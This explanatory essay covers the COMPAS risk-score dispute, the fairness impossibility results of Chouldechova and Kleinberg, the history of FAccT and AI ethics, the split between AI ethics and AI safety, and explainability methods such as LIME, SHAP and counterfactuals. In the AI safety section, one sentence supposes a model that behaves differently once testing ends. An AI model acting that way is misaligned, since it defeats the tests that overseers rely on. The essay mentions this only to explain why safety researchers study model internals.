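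### The company's reply

In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. It had reanalysed ProPublica's data and proposed a different test, which statisticians call predictive parity. A score passes if people labelled higher-risk are equally likely to reoffend, whatever their group.

Of the defendants labelled higher risk, 63% of black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% of white defendants (505 of 854) reoffended. This share is called the positive predictive value (PPV). Because it was similar for both groups, the label meant roughly the same thing for each, though if anything it slightly understated the risk for black defendants.

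Both sides used the same table, but ProPublica looked at the people who had not reoffended and asked how many COMPAS had labelled higher risk, while Northpointe looked at the people with that label and asked how many had reoffended. Hamilton (2019), a legal scholar who studied the exchange, lists the choice of error measure among the "discursive strategies" in it. The two sides also argued about how the data had been handled. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* denied that its reporters had manipulated the data and said they had used the most complete data that each statistical technique allowed.

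Better data would not have ended the disagreement, as the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed. Her explanation depends on the base rate, written p, which is the share of a group that reoffends. In the Broward data it was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connects it to the other rates in one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

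The equation follows from counting people. For example, in a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, 500 reoffend. A score with an FNR of 0.3 correctly flags 70% of them, or 350. If the score's PPV is 0.7, those 350 are 70% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people, and 150 of them are false positives. The other 500 people in the group do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 150 out of 500, or 30%.

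A second group of 1,000 has a base rate of 0.3 and the same PPV and FNR. The score correctly flags 210 of the 300 people who reoffend. To keep the same PPV, it must flag 300 people in total, so 90 are false positives. Those 90 are about 13% of the 700 people who do not reoffend. People who do not reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups and the score misses the same share of reoffenders.

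So if base rates differ between groups, an imperfect score with the same positive predictive value (PPV) for each group can't also have the same false positive and false negative rates for each. Chouldechova calculated that in Broward, giving black and white defendants the same false positive rate and PPV would have meant missing about 70% of the black defendants who went on to reoffend.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for the scores themselves, without choosing a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

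- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group to whom the system gives a 60% risk, 60% should reoffend.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who do not reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who do reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.

A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. Even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal base rates. The proof holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to judges who estimate risk in their heads.

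These theorems show that COMPAS could not have passed every test, but not that the gap had to be as large as it was. If the PPV in the example rose to 0.9 and the FNR fell to 0.1, the false positive rates would be 10% and about 4%, and the gap would shrink from 17 percentage points to about 6. Part of the inequality in Broward came from the program's mediocre accuracy. Only 61% of the people it labelled higher risk reoffended, and for violent crime the figure was 20%.

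### Which errors should count?

Kleinberg and colleagues give a practical argument for calibration. If a score of 7 meant a 40% risk for white defendants and a 60% risk for black ones, a judge who knew this would have a reason to consider race when reading the score. A calibrated score removes that reason. COMPAS was not always calibrated across other groups. In Broward, 61% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

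The argument for equal error rates is that black defendants who will not reoffend have done nothing to deserve a higher average score than white defendants who will not reoffend. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone labelled high risk a longer sentence. Among defendants who will not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the two groups then equals the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the label added a year in prison, Broward's rates would mean that black defendants who were not going to reoffend got about two and a half months more, on average, than their white counterparts.

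The harm done by a wrong score depends on how the score is used. A false positive does obvious harm when a high score leads to a longer sentence. If a high score instead leads to a place on a drug treatment programme, a false positive may waste the place, and a false negative may deprive someone of help. Broward used the scores for release before trial, where the effect is harder to establish. ProPublica found only a slight correlation between higher scores and longer detention, possibly because people with high scores were also poorer and could not pay for bail. The judge who handled most of these hearings said he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years.

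One could also give up equal PPVs and set a different cut-off for each race so that the error rates matched. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be the best choice. But it would mean treating two people with the same score differently because of their race, which many people would also call unfair.

Both sides also used arrests as a stand-in for crimes. American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015, so some people with no new arrest on record had probably reoffended without being caught. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, policing accounts for part of the difference in base rates. Chouldechova warns that this could make tests of fairness misleading, and the warning applies equally to ProPublica's accusation and Northpointe's defence.

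Reporters had found the inequality without seeing the secret weights, and seeing them would not have shown whether to equalise error rates across groups or make a given score mean the same thing for every group. To choose, someone has to decide which mistakes are worse, and for whom. People who had first asked to see the formula were now arguing about what a fair formula would do.

### Was the secrecy worth anything?

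Two studies found that simple models predicted about as well as COMPAS, although the usual defence of a complicated or proprietary tool is that it predicts better than the alternatives. Justice Abrahamson had cited the first, a 2014 study in which a model using only a person's gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests did as well as COMPAS. In January 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in *Science Advances* that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and that a model using only age and previous convictions did about as well.

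In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant complained that the researchers had not tested their results on an independent sample. It also said they had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs to predict reoffending, when most of these measured a person's needs and played no part in the risk score. The correction may well be right, but it does little to help the company's case. If the risk score uses only a few facts, a defendant could have followed the calculation. Outsiders also had to guess how many facts it used because the company kept the calculation secret.

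The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues concluded that secrecy was the main wrong, more than the disputed fairness metric. A mistake in a defendant's record can change the score, and a defendant who doesn't know how the score works will have trouble noticing. ProPublica interviewed a Florida man, James Rivelli, who was surprised to have scored only 3 after five years in a Massachusetts prison. He guessed that Broward County didn't count prison time in other states. COMPAS is supposed to include records from the whole country, so either someone had left out his Massachusetts record or the formula gave it little weight, and he couldn't find out which. Rudin has made a broader case for interpretable models, and Garrett and Rudin (2024) argue that "glass box" systems, which people can fully interpret, can be more accurate than black boxes, so courts need not give up accuracy to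 use them.

Her argument is persuasive about Loomis. He could have contested a published formula line by line, and the judges would not have had to guess how it used gender. But Chouldechova's equation applies to published formulas too. If a four-line formula had equal PPVs for groups with different base rates, its error rates would still be unequal. Publication would change who could take part in the argument, since defendants and their lawyers could see which facts drove the inequality and object to using them.

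### Why this score became famous

Predictions of this kind have influenced American criminal justice since the 1920s, and credit scoring had already drawn similar complaints about race, but COMPAS received far more public attention. In *Opening the Black Box* (2025), the law professor Jessica Eaglin looks for the reason in the protests that followed the police killing of Michael Brown, a black teenager, in Ferguson, Missouri, on 9 August 2014.

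Eaglin uses each part of the "black box" metaphor to describe what changed. The whole phrase stands for technology, which people tended to associate with progress in criminal justice until they saw pictures of armoured vehicles and tear gas in Ferguson. "Black" stands for race, which moved from the work of racial justice advocates to the centre of criminal law scholarship. "Box" stands for the cell, because federal investigators found that Ferguson's courts were using the threat of jail to collect fines. A secret program that helped to decide who was locked up, and was more likely to wrongly rate black people as high risk, raised all three concerns.

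Eaglin claims that Ferguson opened the way for a wider debate, not that the protests caused the criticism of algorithms. Some of that criticism came earlier. On 1 August 2014, eight days before Brown's death, the US Attorney General, Eric Holder, warned that risk scores might worsen unjust disparities. Eaglin's claim is plausible but hard to test, since Pasquale's book, *Loomis* and ProPublica's report all appeared within the next two years.

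Eaglin is more critical of the metaphor's effect on legal scholars. They usually take "black box" to mean a machine's hidden workings, so they propose to fix the machine, or the law that governs it, one technology at a time. Eaglin thinks the unexamined part may instead be people's assumptions about race and punishment. She wants scholars to follow the activists who considered risk scores alongside tasers and electronic monitoring and asked how they all affected the same communities. Broward County bought COMPAS because its jail was crowded, and a county can't use equal error rates or predictive parity to determine how many people it should hold before trial.

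## How did the critique become an academic field, and what else fed that field?

ProPublica's investigation made the fairness of algorithms a public argument in 2016, but some computer scientists had started meeting about it a year and a half earlier. Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas ran a workshop in Montreal on 12 December 2014, according to NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. The workshop had the same name, FAT/ML for short, and took place during NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the largest machine learning conferences. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil wrote on her blog, mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), that she was excited it had happened at all. When she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, she knew of nobody else interested in them.

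### From a workshop to a conference

The organisers wanted to respond to people's "growing anxieties" about the use of machine learning to make important decisions in areas such as employment, health care and policing. They wrote in their call for the workshop, on the NeurIPS site, that the White House shared these concerns, and that at the start of 2014 President Obama had called for a 90-day review of big data. The reviewers warned that decisions based on big data could discriminate against people even if nobody intended it. They also thought an "opaque decision-making environment" and an "impenetrable set of algorithms" threatened people's autonomy.

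The call listed four main questions for researchers. How can a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, stay accurate without discriminating? Can it be powerful and still easy to interpret? Will it keep working once the public knows which signals it relies on? Is there a practical way to test whether an existing classifier complies with a policy? Credit bureaus had cited the third concern to justify secrecy, since they expected people to game a published formula. The call presented it as a problem that researchers might solve. While Citron and Pasquale had asked for new legal rights that same year, Hardt and Barocas also hoped for "novel computational solutions".

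Meanwhile, reporters had been testing algorithms from the outside. The media scholar Nicholas Diakopoulos called this "algorithmic accountability reporting", and his 2014 report on it for Columbia University was subtitled *On the Investigation of Black Boxes*. His examples in a later article, quoted in slides from the British research project SOCIAM, range from simple charts of a statistical model for correcting unemployment figures to a 2012 investigation that reverse-engineered online price discrimination. Reverse engineering means working out a system's rules from its behaviour, as Ashby's experimenter did with the sealed box. ProPublica's work on COMPAS belongs to the same tradition.

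By February 2018 the workshop had grown into a conference called FAT*, with Barocas as its general chair. The press release FAT* (2018) promised 17 peer-reviewed papers and more than 450 attendees at New York University's law school. The asterisk signalled a scope wider than machine learning, as the conference also drew on workshops about recommender systems, language processing and other subjects. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, in 2019. It took its present name, FAccT, right after the 2020 meeting, according to ACM FAccT's *Sponsors and Supporters*.

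An early FAT* announcement lists the dangers the conference was meant to study. Algorithms could entrench biases, reduce accountability, hinder due process and widen the information gap between the people who produce data and the organisations that hold it. Citron had raised the concern about due process in 2008, and Pasquale called the information gap a one-way mirror.

Sebastian Benthall attended the first conference and thought the participants were turning ethics into mathematics. Benthall (2018) points out in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* that one of the two best-paper awards went to a study that quantified the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Few papers criticised large technology companies directly, and many examined software used by local governments. He was also uneasy about a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who had found that commercial face-analysis products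 performed worst on darker-skinned women. The speakers were proud that some of the companies had since improved their products, but others in the room found it hard to celebrate better surveillance tools.

*Four Years of FAccT* (2022) offers some support for Benthall's impression. Laufer, Jain and colleagues sorted the 224 papers from the first four conferences by topic, allowing a paper to count under several. Fairness came up in 69% of them, and transparency and accountability in 26% each. Most of the fairness papers dealt with unequal outcomes between groups, and only a few with fair procedures. The accountability papers mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards and contained little about regulation.

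Citron had wanted hearings for people on benefits, and Pasquale had wanted regulators with real powers. Researchers at the conference adopted their vocabulary but worked mostly on the part of the critique that they could define and measure. Over the four years, the conference broadened to include more papers from law, ethics and the social sciences. Laufer and colleagues admit that they began their study convinced that the field needed more variety.

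### What AI Now wanted to ban

In October 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo published "There is a blind spot in AI research" in *Nature*. They argued that fears about the future of AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use, and that researchers had no agreed way to assess how those systems affected people. They proposed a "social-systems analysis", which would consider a system's possible effects on everyone it touched, from its design to its use.

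Crawford was already building an organisation for this kind of work. In July 2016 she and Meredith Whittaker of Google had chaired the first AI Now symposium, held with two offices of the Obama White House. The AI Now Institute opened at New York University in 2017. That autumn it published ten recommendations. The first was that core public agencies, such as those responsible for criminal justice, health care, welfare and education, "should no longer use 'black box' AI and algorithmic systems".

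The *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) says that "black box" systems include "the unreviewed or unvalidated use of pre-trained models", systems licensed from outside vendors, and algorithmic processes that an agency creates for itself. It is unclear whether "unreviewed or unvalidated" applies to all three or only to the pre-trained models. If it applies only to the models, agencies would have to give up every system they licensed or built. But the report also says that "at a minimum" these systems should be open to public auditing, testing and review, and subject to accountability standards, which makes little sense if agencies must stop using them all. The phrase therefore probably applies to all three.

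On that reading, whether a system is a "black box" depends mainly on whether outsiders can test it, rather than on how hard it is to understand. Colorado's benefits system ran on tables that programmers could read, but it would count as a black box if nobody outside the agency could test it. A neural network that no one could follow might be acceptable if outsiders had examined its results and someone was accountable for them. This reading keeps the political complaint about black boxes and mostly leaves out the epistemic one. The political complaint is easier to act on, because an agency can arrange a review of a model it can't explain.

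The AI Now Institute's *Let's begin by removing 'black box' algorithms from core public agencies* argued its case by citing ProPublica's findings and a successful lawsuit by Texas teachers, whose school district had evaluated them with a flawed secret algorithm. It also compared AI to medicine. A new drug must pass trials before it reaches patients, and monitoring continues afterwards, whereas agencies were adopting AI with no standard tests. The comparison supports testing better than it supports openness, since a regulator can approve a drug even when nobody fully understands how it works.

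The other nine recommendations went beyond secrecy to cover trials before release, monitoring afterwards, surveillance at work, the origins of training data, the lack of women and minorities in the industry, and the enforcement of ethical codes. In three years, the complaint about black boxes had become the first item on a list of ten. Barocas, who had helped start FAT/ML, was one of the report's two editors.

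### Counting the papers

The number of articles whose titles mention both AI and ethics rose from 10 in 2015 to 342 in 2020, according to a count by Borenstein and colleagues cited in *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025).

A thirty-four-fold rise in five years shows that the label caught on, but it is a poor measure of work on the subject. The count would miss Pasquale's book, Chouldechova's paper on fair prediction and the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues, because none of them has either term in its title. It would include a paper on whether an AI system could follow Kant's ethics, if the title used one of the terms. Research on AI as a whole was also growing quickly, and the figures do not show how much of the rise came from that.

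*On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (Prates, Avelar and Lamb, 2018) searched leading AI, machine learning and robotics conferences and journals for ethics-related terms. The search shows whether technical researchers were using those terms in their own venues, though a paper can mention ethics without containing any ethical analysis.

Counting the papers at one conference avoids the problem of relying on titles. FAccT grew from 17 papers in 2018 (press release for the first meeting) to 206 in 2025 (Silva and Oduro 2026, *Whose Safety?*). Even so, FAccT and two similar conferences published only 2.5% of the 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 that Silva and Oduro collected from ten leading AI conferences.

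The founders of FAT/ML do not seem to have started with the ethics label either. Their 2014 call refers to "normative and legal issues" and never mentions ethics. The call for the fifth workshop, FAT/ML (2018), said that machine learning raised "new ethical, legal, and technical challenges". A second conference, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), began the same year.

### Roots outside the critique

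Philosophers and engineers had been arguing about the ethics of computing for decades. Tollon and Vallor begin their history with Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who wrote in the 1950s about how information technology might affect freedom and happiness. In the 1960s the computer scientist Donn Parker complained that people left their ethics at the door when they entered a computer centre. He pushed the ACM to adopt guidelines for professional conduct in 1966.

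The philosopher Walter Maner introduced the term "computer ethics" in the 1970s. He thought that computers created entirely new moral problems, while Deborah Johnson, who wrote an early textbook on the subject, thought that they created new versions of old ones. In 1985, James Moor argued that computers raise special problems because they are "logically malleable", meaning that they can do anything people can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and logical steps. They therefore keep creating situations for which nobody has made a policy. Moor's argument does not depend on secrecy, since even a simple, public program could do something that no existing rule covers.

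Researchers in machine ethics, which grew up in the 2000s, asked whether a machine could make moral decisions. Some wanted to program it with explicit rules, and others wanted it to learn. Robot ethicists, who held their first conference in Sanremo, Italy, in 2004, asked, among other things, who would be responsible for what a robot soldier did. Self-driving cars later brought these questions to the public through the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to let several people die or save them by killing one. Publishing a car's code would let people predict its behavior, but somebody would still have to decide what the right choice was.

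Concern about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, also fed the field. Tollon and Vallor describe a 2012 conference on the risks of artificial general intelligence as the first conference on the ethics of AI. In an essay excerpted by Public Seminar, the philosopher Peter Asaro writes that DeepMind's founders insisted on an ethics board when Google was negotiating to buy their AI company, a process that began in 2013. Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, reportedly joined the board, but Google revealed very little about its membership or its work.

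Criticism of racism and sexism in technology also began early. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer system that the Kansas City police began using in the 1960s. The system helped decide where to send officers, based partly on the race of people arrested and the number of crimes in each area, and it led to heavier policing of the city's black residents. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who had helped automate American banking, argued that computers tended to preserve existing power because they offered technical fixes in place of social change. More recently, Safiya Noble wrote about search engines that repeat stereotypes of women of colour, and Ruha Benjamin coined the phrase "the New Jim Code" for technology that reinforces racial hierarchy.

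Finally, Silva and Oduro say that AI ethics grew out of empirical work on systems in use. They cite Buolamwini and Gebru on face analysis, Noble on search, and Obermeyer and colleagues on a health-care algorithm that referred too few black patients for extra help.

### Four histories

These accounts disagree partly because they explain different things. Tollon and Vallor explain "responsible AI", a label that companies and consultancies took up in 2017, and they include nearly everyone who thought about responsibility and computing over seventy years. They say the field called AI ethics had barely begun before 2010. It expanded after neural networks became commercially useful, and incidents in hiring, facial recognition, criminal sentencing and voter profiling then drew attention to it.

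Asaro doubts that AI ethics is a distinct field and calls it an "amalgamation". He traces one part to machine and robot ethics, and another to critics in the 2010s who examined how technology treated poor people and minorities. He says the ACM conferences explored the critics' concerns more technically. He thinks the term "AI ethics" succeeded because it was vague enough for everyone to use, including companies that hoped to avoid regulation. This explains the term's spread better than it explains why people first worried about algorithms.

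Birhane and colleagues divide the field into philosophical, computational and critical work, and think the critical work is the most promising. Yet they found that most of the 526 papers they read from FAccT and AIES gave only shallow attention to the harm AI does to marginalised groups. Critics of racism and sexism may have founded the field, but they had not gained control of its main conferences by 2021.

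Each history also gives a large role to its authors' own field or cause. Tollon and Vallor work for a £15.9 million programme that aims to bring the arts and humanities into responsible AI, and they stress what the humanities contributed. Asaro co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and his account begins with robots. Silva and Oduro want to contrast AI ethics with AI safety, so an origin in documented harm to black people suits their argument. This is a reason to check their claims against other evidence, though it doesn't make them wrong.

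### A cause or a convenient label?

If the black box critique caused the field, it should have come before it, the founders should have mentioned it, and later researchers should have cited it. If people instead applied the term "black box" afterwards to work they were already doing, the term should appear mainly in introductions and funding applications. The evidence on these points is mixed.

The dates rule out the simplest explanations of how the field began. Pasquale's book came out in 2015, after the first FAT/ML workshop, so it cannot have inspired that workshop, although his and Citron's earlier articles might have. The dates also weaken the account in *Whose Safety?*, because the three studies it cites are from 2018 and 2019. Buolamwini and Gebru presented theirs at the first FAT* conference, after four years of workshops. A broader version of the claim still fits the dates, since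 reporters were investigating price discrimination in 2012. Computer ethics and the 2012 conference both clearly came early enough to have contributed, but that alone does not show that they did.

The founders' own statements are better evidence. The 2014 call raises two concerns, discrimination and opacity, and cites the White House report on both, but it names no legal scholar. AI Now's first recommendation uses the words "black box" and appeals to due process, which is very close to Citron's argument. So the critique helped to motivate these institutions, but concern about discrimination was at least as prominent. However, founders have reasons to present their work as an answer to a government's call, and Hardt and Barocas may have been interested in these problems long before Obama ordered his review.

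However, neither Citron nor Pasquale wrote the most-cited paper in any of the ten largest clusters that Laufer and colleagues found when they mapped which papers cite each other around FAccT. The most-cited paper in the fairness cluster was by Hardt and colleagues, and the one in the explainability cluster presented a method for explaining a classifier's predictions. Asaro's examples of social critique include O'Neil, Noble and Benjamin, but not Pasquale.

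But a computer scientist who reads Pasquale and decides to study fairness may then cite mostly other computer scientists. The databases behind the map were also incomplete, and collections of research papers are a poor place to look for a book's influence. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), which used citations to trace a neighbouring field, also cautions that authors may cite well-known works to reassure publishers and leave out works that overlap with their own to seem original.

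Money may explain the field's growth better than its origin. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, the MacArthur Foundation, Google, Facebook and the software company H2O.ai funded the first FAT* conference. AI Now's 2017 report had four authors, two of whom held posts at Google or Microsoft. Pasquale had named Google as one of the chief keepers of black boxes, yet the company was paying for research on transparency. Company money could help explain why so few of the first papers criticised large technology firms, but Benthall offers no evidence that funders influenced the choice of subjects, and local governments may have been easier to study.

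Explainability is the principle in AI ethics most closely tied to the black box critique. In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, the philosopher Emanuele Ratti writes that it seems to be the only principle in the field that is specific to AI, since fairness, privacy and the avoidance of harm all come from elsewhere. He adds that explainability can be reduced to older principles such as justice and respect for autonomy. Ratti also describes a large part of the field whose authors compare what a system does with principles such as fairness and pay little attention to how it works.

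### The split with AI safety

AI safety is research on keeping advanced AI from causing catastrophes, through misuse or loss of human control. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces it to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that a superintelligence might destroy humanity. The paper traces AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) agrees that the two fields have different backgrounds, but says both took shape in the mid-2010s, as organisations began to put AI to practical use.

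Both fields object to opacity, but Roytburg and Miller point out that ethicists pursue transparency, so that people can understand the decisions that affect them, while safety researchers pursue interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside a model. A single explanation will rarely satisfy both. The woman whose bank refused her loan would be satisfied to learn that £4,000 less debt would have changed the result. A safety researcher who wants to know whether a model will behave differently once the tests are over would learn almost nothing from that, because she needs to know what is happening inside the network.

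The shared problem has not brought ethics and safety researchers together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on ethics or safety from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Only 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two. But these figures make the division look cleaner than it is. The study sorted papers by keywords, so two papers on the same problem could land in different camps because one used "transparency" and the other used "interpretability". Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used vocabulary from both camps.

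Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort each of the 69,290 papers they studied into a single category. Safety research rose from 0.5% of the papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. Work on opacity is now scattered across their categories. They count research on interpreting highly capable systems as safety, but usually group research on explaining narrower ones, such as loan-scoring models, with reliability in a separate category. Much of the research that descends most directly from complaints about black boxes therefore counts as neither ethics nor safety.

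Many ethicists believe safety research takes money and attention away from people AI is already harming, much as Crawford and Calo argued in 2016. Asaro goes further and calls the focus on the distant future a form of "ethics washing", because it leaves companies' current business alone. Safety researchers can reply that extinction would be worse than any present harm. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said he considers the replacement of humans by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias. Engineers complain that calls for "justice" are hard to turn into changes to a model.

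The growth figures cannot settle this dispute, because safety research could have expanded by drawing in new people and new money. Ethics would then have a smaller share of the total without having lost researchers or funding. To show that one field grew by taking people and money from the other, someone would have to trace where researchers and grants moved. The two sides have less reason to compete over opacity, since both could use a method that reliably revealed how a large model reaches its outputs.

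## Can an opaque model be explained?

About forty years before Pasquale published *The Black Box Society*, computer scientists were building programs that could explain their output to doctors. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, which identified infections and recommended antibiotics. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules drawn from human specialists. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) discusses one of its rules: if a patient has an infection and lives in the San Joaquin Valley in California, the infection may be fungal.

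Because people had written the rules, the program could display them. When a similar system called XPLAIN prompted a doctor for a patient's blood calcium level, the doctor could ask why and would read that the program was preparing to begin therapy and was checking for sensitivity due to calcium. Physicians who ranked fifteen desirable abilities for such systems put explaining decisions first and never making a wrong diagnosis fourteenth.

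But the displayed rules often explained very little. The San Joaquin rule, for example, doesn't mention the fungus in the valley's soil that makes living there relevant. In 1988 Johanna Moore and William Swartout criticised the "recap as explanation" myth, the belief that a program could explain itself by repeating its steps. They wanted programs to hold a conversation, taking account of what the user already knew and trying again if the first explanation failed. Researchers also let users ask why a program had not reached some other conclusion. But expert systems also had practical problems. A consultation with MYCIN took twenty minutes, and hospital wards had no computer terminals. Expert systems went out of favour, and Mueller and colleagues describe an "explainability winter" from the early 1990s to the early 2010s.

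The demand for explanation predates the social critics, who wanted it for a different purpose. MYCIN's designers hoped explanations would lead doctors to accept good advice, while Citron wanted people to be able to contest bad decisions. Even a bare recap of how a decision was reached might have been enough for Citron's purpose. A cancer patient in Colorado who saw the income limit used to refuse her could have compared it with the law.

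### What the Pentagon wanted explained

Neural networks revived interest in explanation because they worked well but contained no rules to display. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence, or XAI. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha give two examples of its intended users, an intelligence analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's alerts to investigate and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission. Both need to know when to rely on the machine. The programme focused on people who use AI systems and gave little attention to the people those systems are used to assess.

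Eleven teams developed explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams changed neural networks to learn more understandable features. Others built models that people could interpret from the start. A third approach was to experiment on any finished model from outside, as Ashby's engineer did with his sealed box. The teams were to compare people using an explainable system with full, partial or no explanations, and people using an ordinary system that could not produce explanations.

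DARPA's Matt Turek summarised the results in slides from July 2021. About 12,700 people had taken part in the studies, some 10,800 of them unsupervised. They preferred systems that gave explanations, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and helped more when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse.

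In one study, radiologists looked at examples that a program had selected to explain its diagnoses of collapsed lungs. Afterwards they were better at predicting the program's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. A good explanation of a model should help people predict its output in this way, but that alone would not make anyone a better radiologist. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models* (2021), by another team, reported that many systems that had seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and hard to explain at all.

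### LIME and the wolf in the snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known way of experimenting on a finished model. LIME fits a much simpler model that behaves roughly like the original for inputs close to one particular case, but it doesn't try to describe the whole model.

Suppose a model has labelled a photograph of a husky as a wolf. LIME explains the label in five steps:

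1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make a large number of copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run every copy through the model and record the probability it gives for "wolf".
4. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
5. Fit a formula that adds up a score for each visible patch, using only a few patches, so that its totals match the recorded probabilities as closely as possible.

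If f is the original model, g is the simple formula and π is the weight on each copy, the last step chooses g to make this sum small:

Σ π × (f − g)²

The patches with the highest scores are the explanation. In this case they were the snow behind the dog.

Ribeiro and colleagues had made the model faulty on purpose, by training it on twenty photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the model had classified a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Ten students trusted the model, and twelve suggested that it might be using snow. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

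The result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The same students answered twice with no comparison group, so some might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. Patches of the image could also show this particular flaw. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model called sepia photographs "retro", no selection of patches could explain it, because the colour covers the whole image.

Their other example is better evidence, since nobody had planted the flaw. A model trained to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity was right 94% of the time on messages it had not seen in training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. When the researchers tried it on ordinary websites about religion, its accuracy fell to 57%. A version trained without many of these misleading words scored lower on the original test, at 89%,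 but reached 69% on the websites. People with no training in machine learning could usually pick the better version by comparing the explanations, but they would have picked the worse one from the test scores alone.

### SHAP and the division of credit

LIME's weights depend on choices, such as how to measure similarity, that its inventors made by rule of thumb. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed a more principled method called SHAP. It draws on the work of the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who asked in the 1950s how members of a team should divide what they earn together. SHAP treats the features, the individual facts that go into a prediction, as the team members and the model's output as the earnings they divide.

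Suppose a model predicts the chance that a borrower will default. With no information about a particular applicant, it predicts 0.3, the average for everyone. Given only her income, it predicts 0.5. Given only her debts, it predicts 0.4, and given both, 0.8. How much of the rise from 0.3 to 0.8 is due to her income?

The answer depends on which fact comes first, so SHAP tries both orders and takes the average:

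| Order | Added by income | Added by debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Debt first | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Income gets 0.3 and debt gets 0.2, which together make up the whole rise of 0.5. For any number of features M, the share of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

S is each possible set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in it, and f(S) is the model's prediction using only the features in S. The factorial fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, this share is always one half.

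Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The numbers add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present.

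Twenty features can form over a million different sets, so SHAP usually has to estimate each feature's share from a sample. Most models also can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other people, often as if the features were unrelated. This can produce applicants who could hardly exist, such as a student with forty years of employment.

The shares are also easy to misread. Knowing her income alone adds 0.2 and knowing her debts alone adds 0.1, but knowing both adds 0.5. The other 0.2 comes from the combination, and SHAP splits it equally between them. She could not tell from the final figures that a combination was involved. Debt's share of 0.2 also does not mean that paying off her debts would lower her risk by 0.2, since SHAP compares knowing her debts with not knowing them.

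### The smallest change

An applicant who wants to know what to do next may be better off with a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the facts would have to differ for the result to change and doesn't require the applicant to understand the model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) developed the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with European data protection law in mind. They give the example of a person who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000.

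To find such a statement, a computer keeps the model fixed and varies the applicant. It looks for an altered applicant x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the model's output is from the desired result, y′. The second measures how far the altered applicant is from the real one, x. The computer raises λ, the weight on the first part, until the output is close enough to y′.

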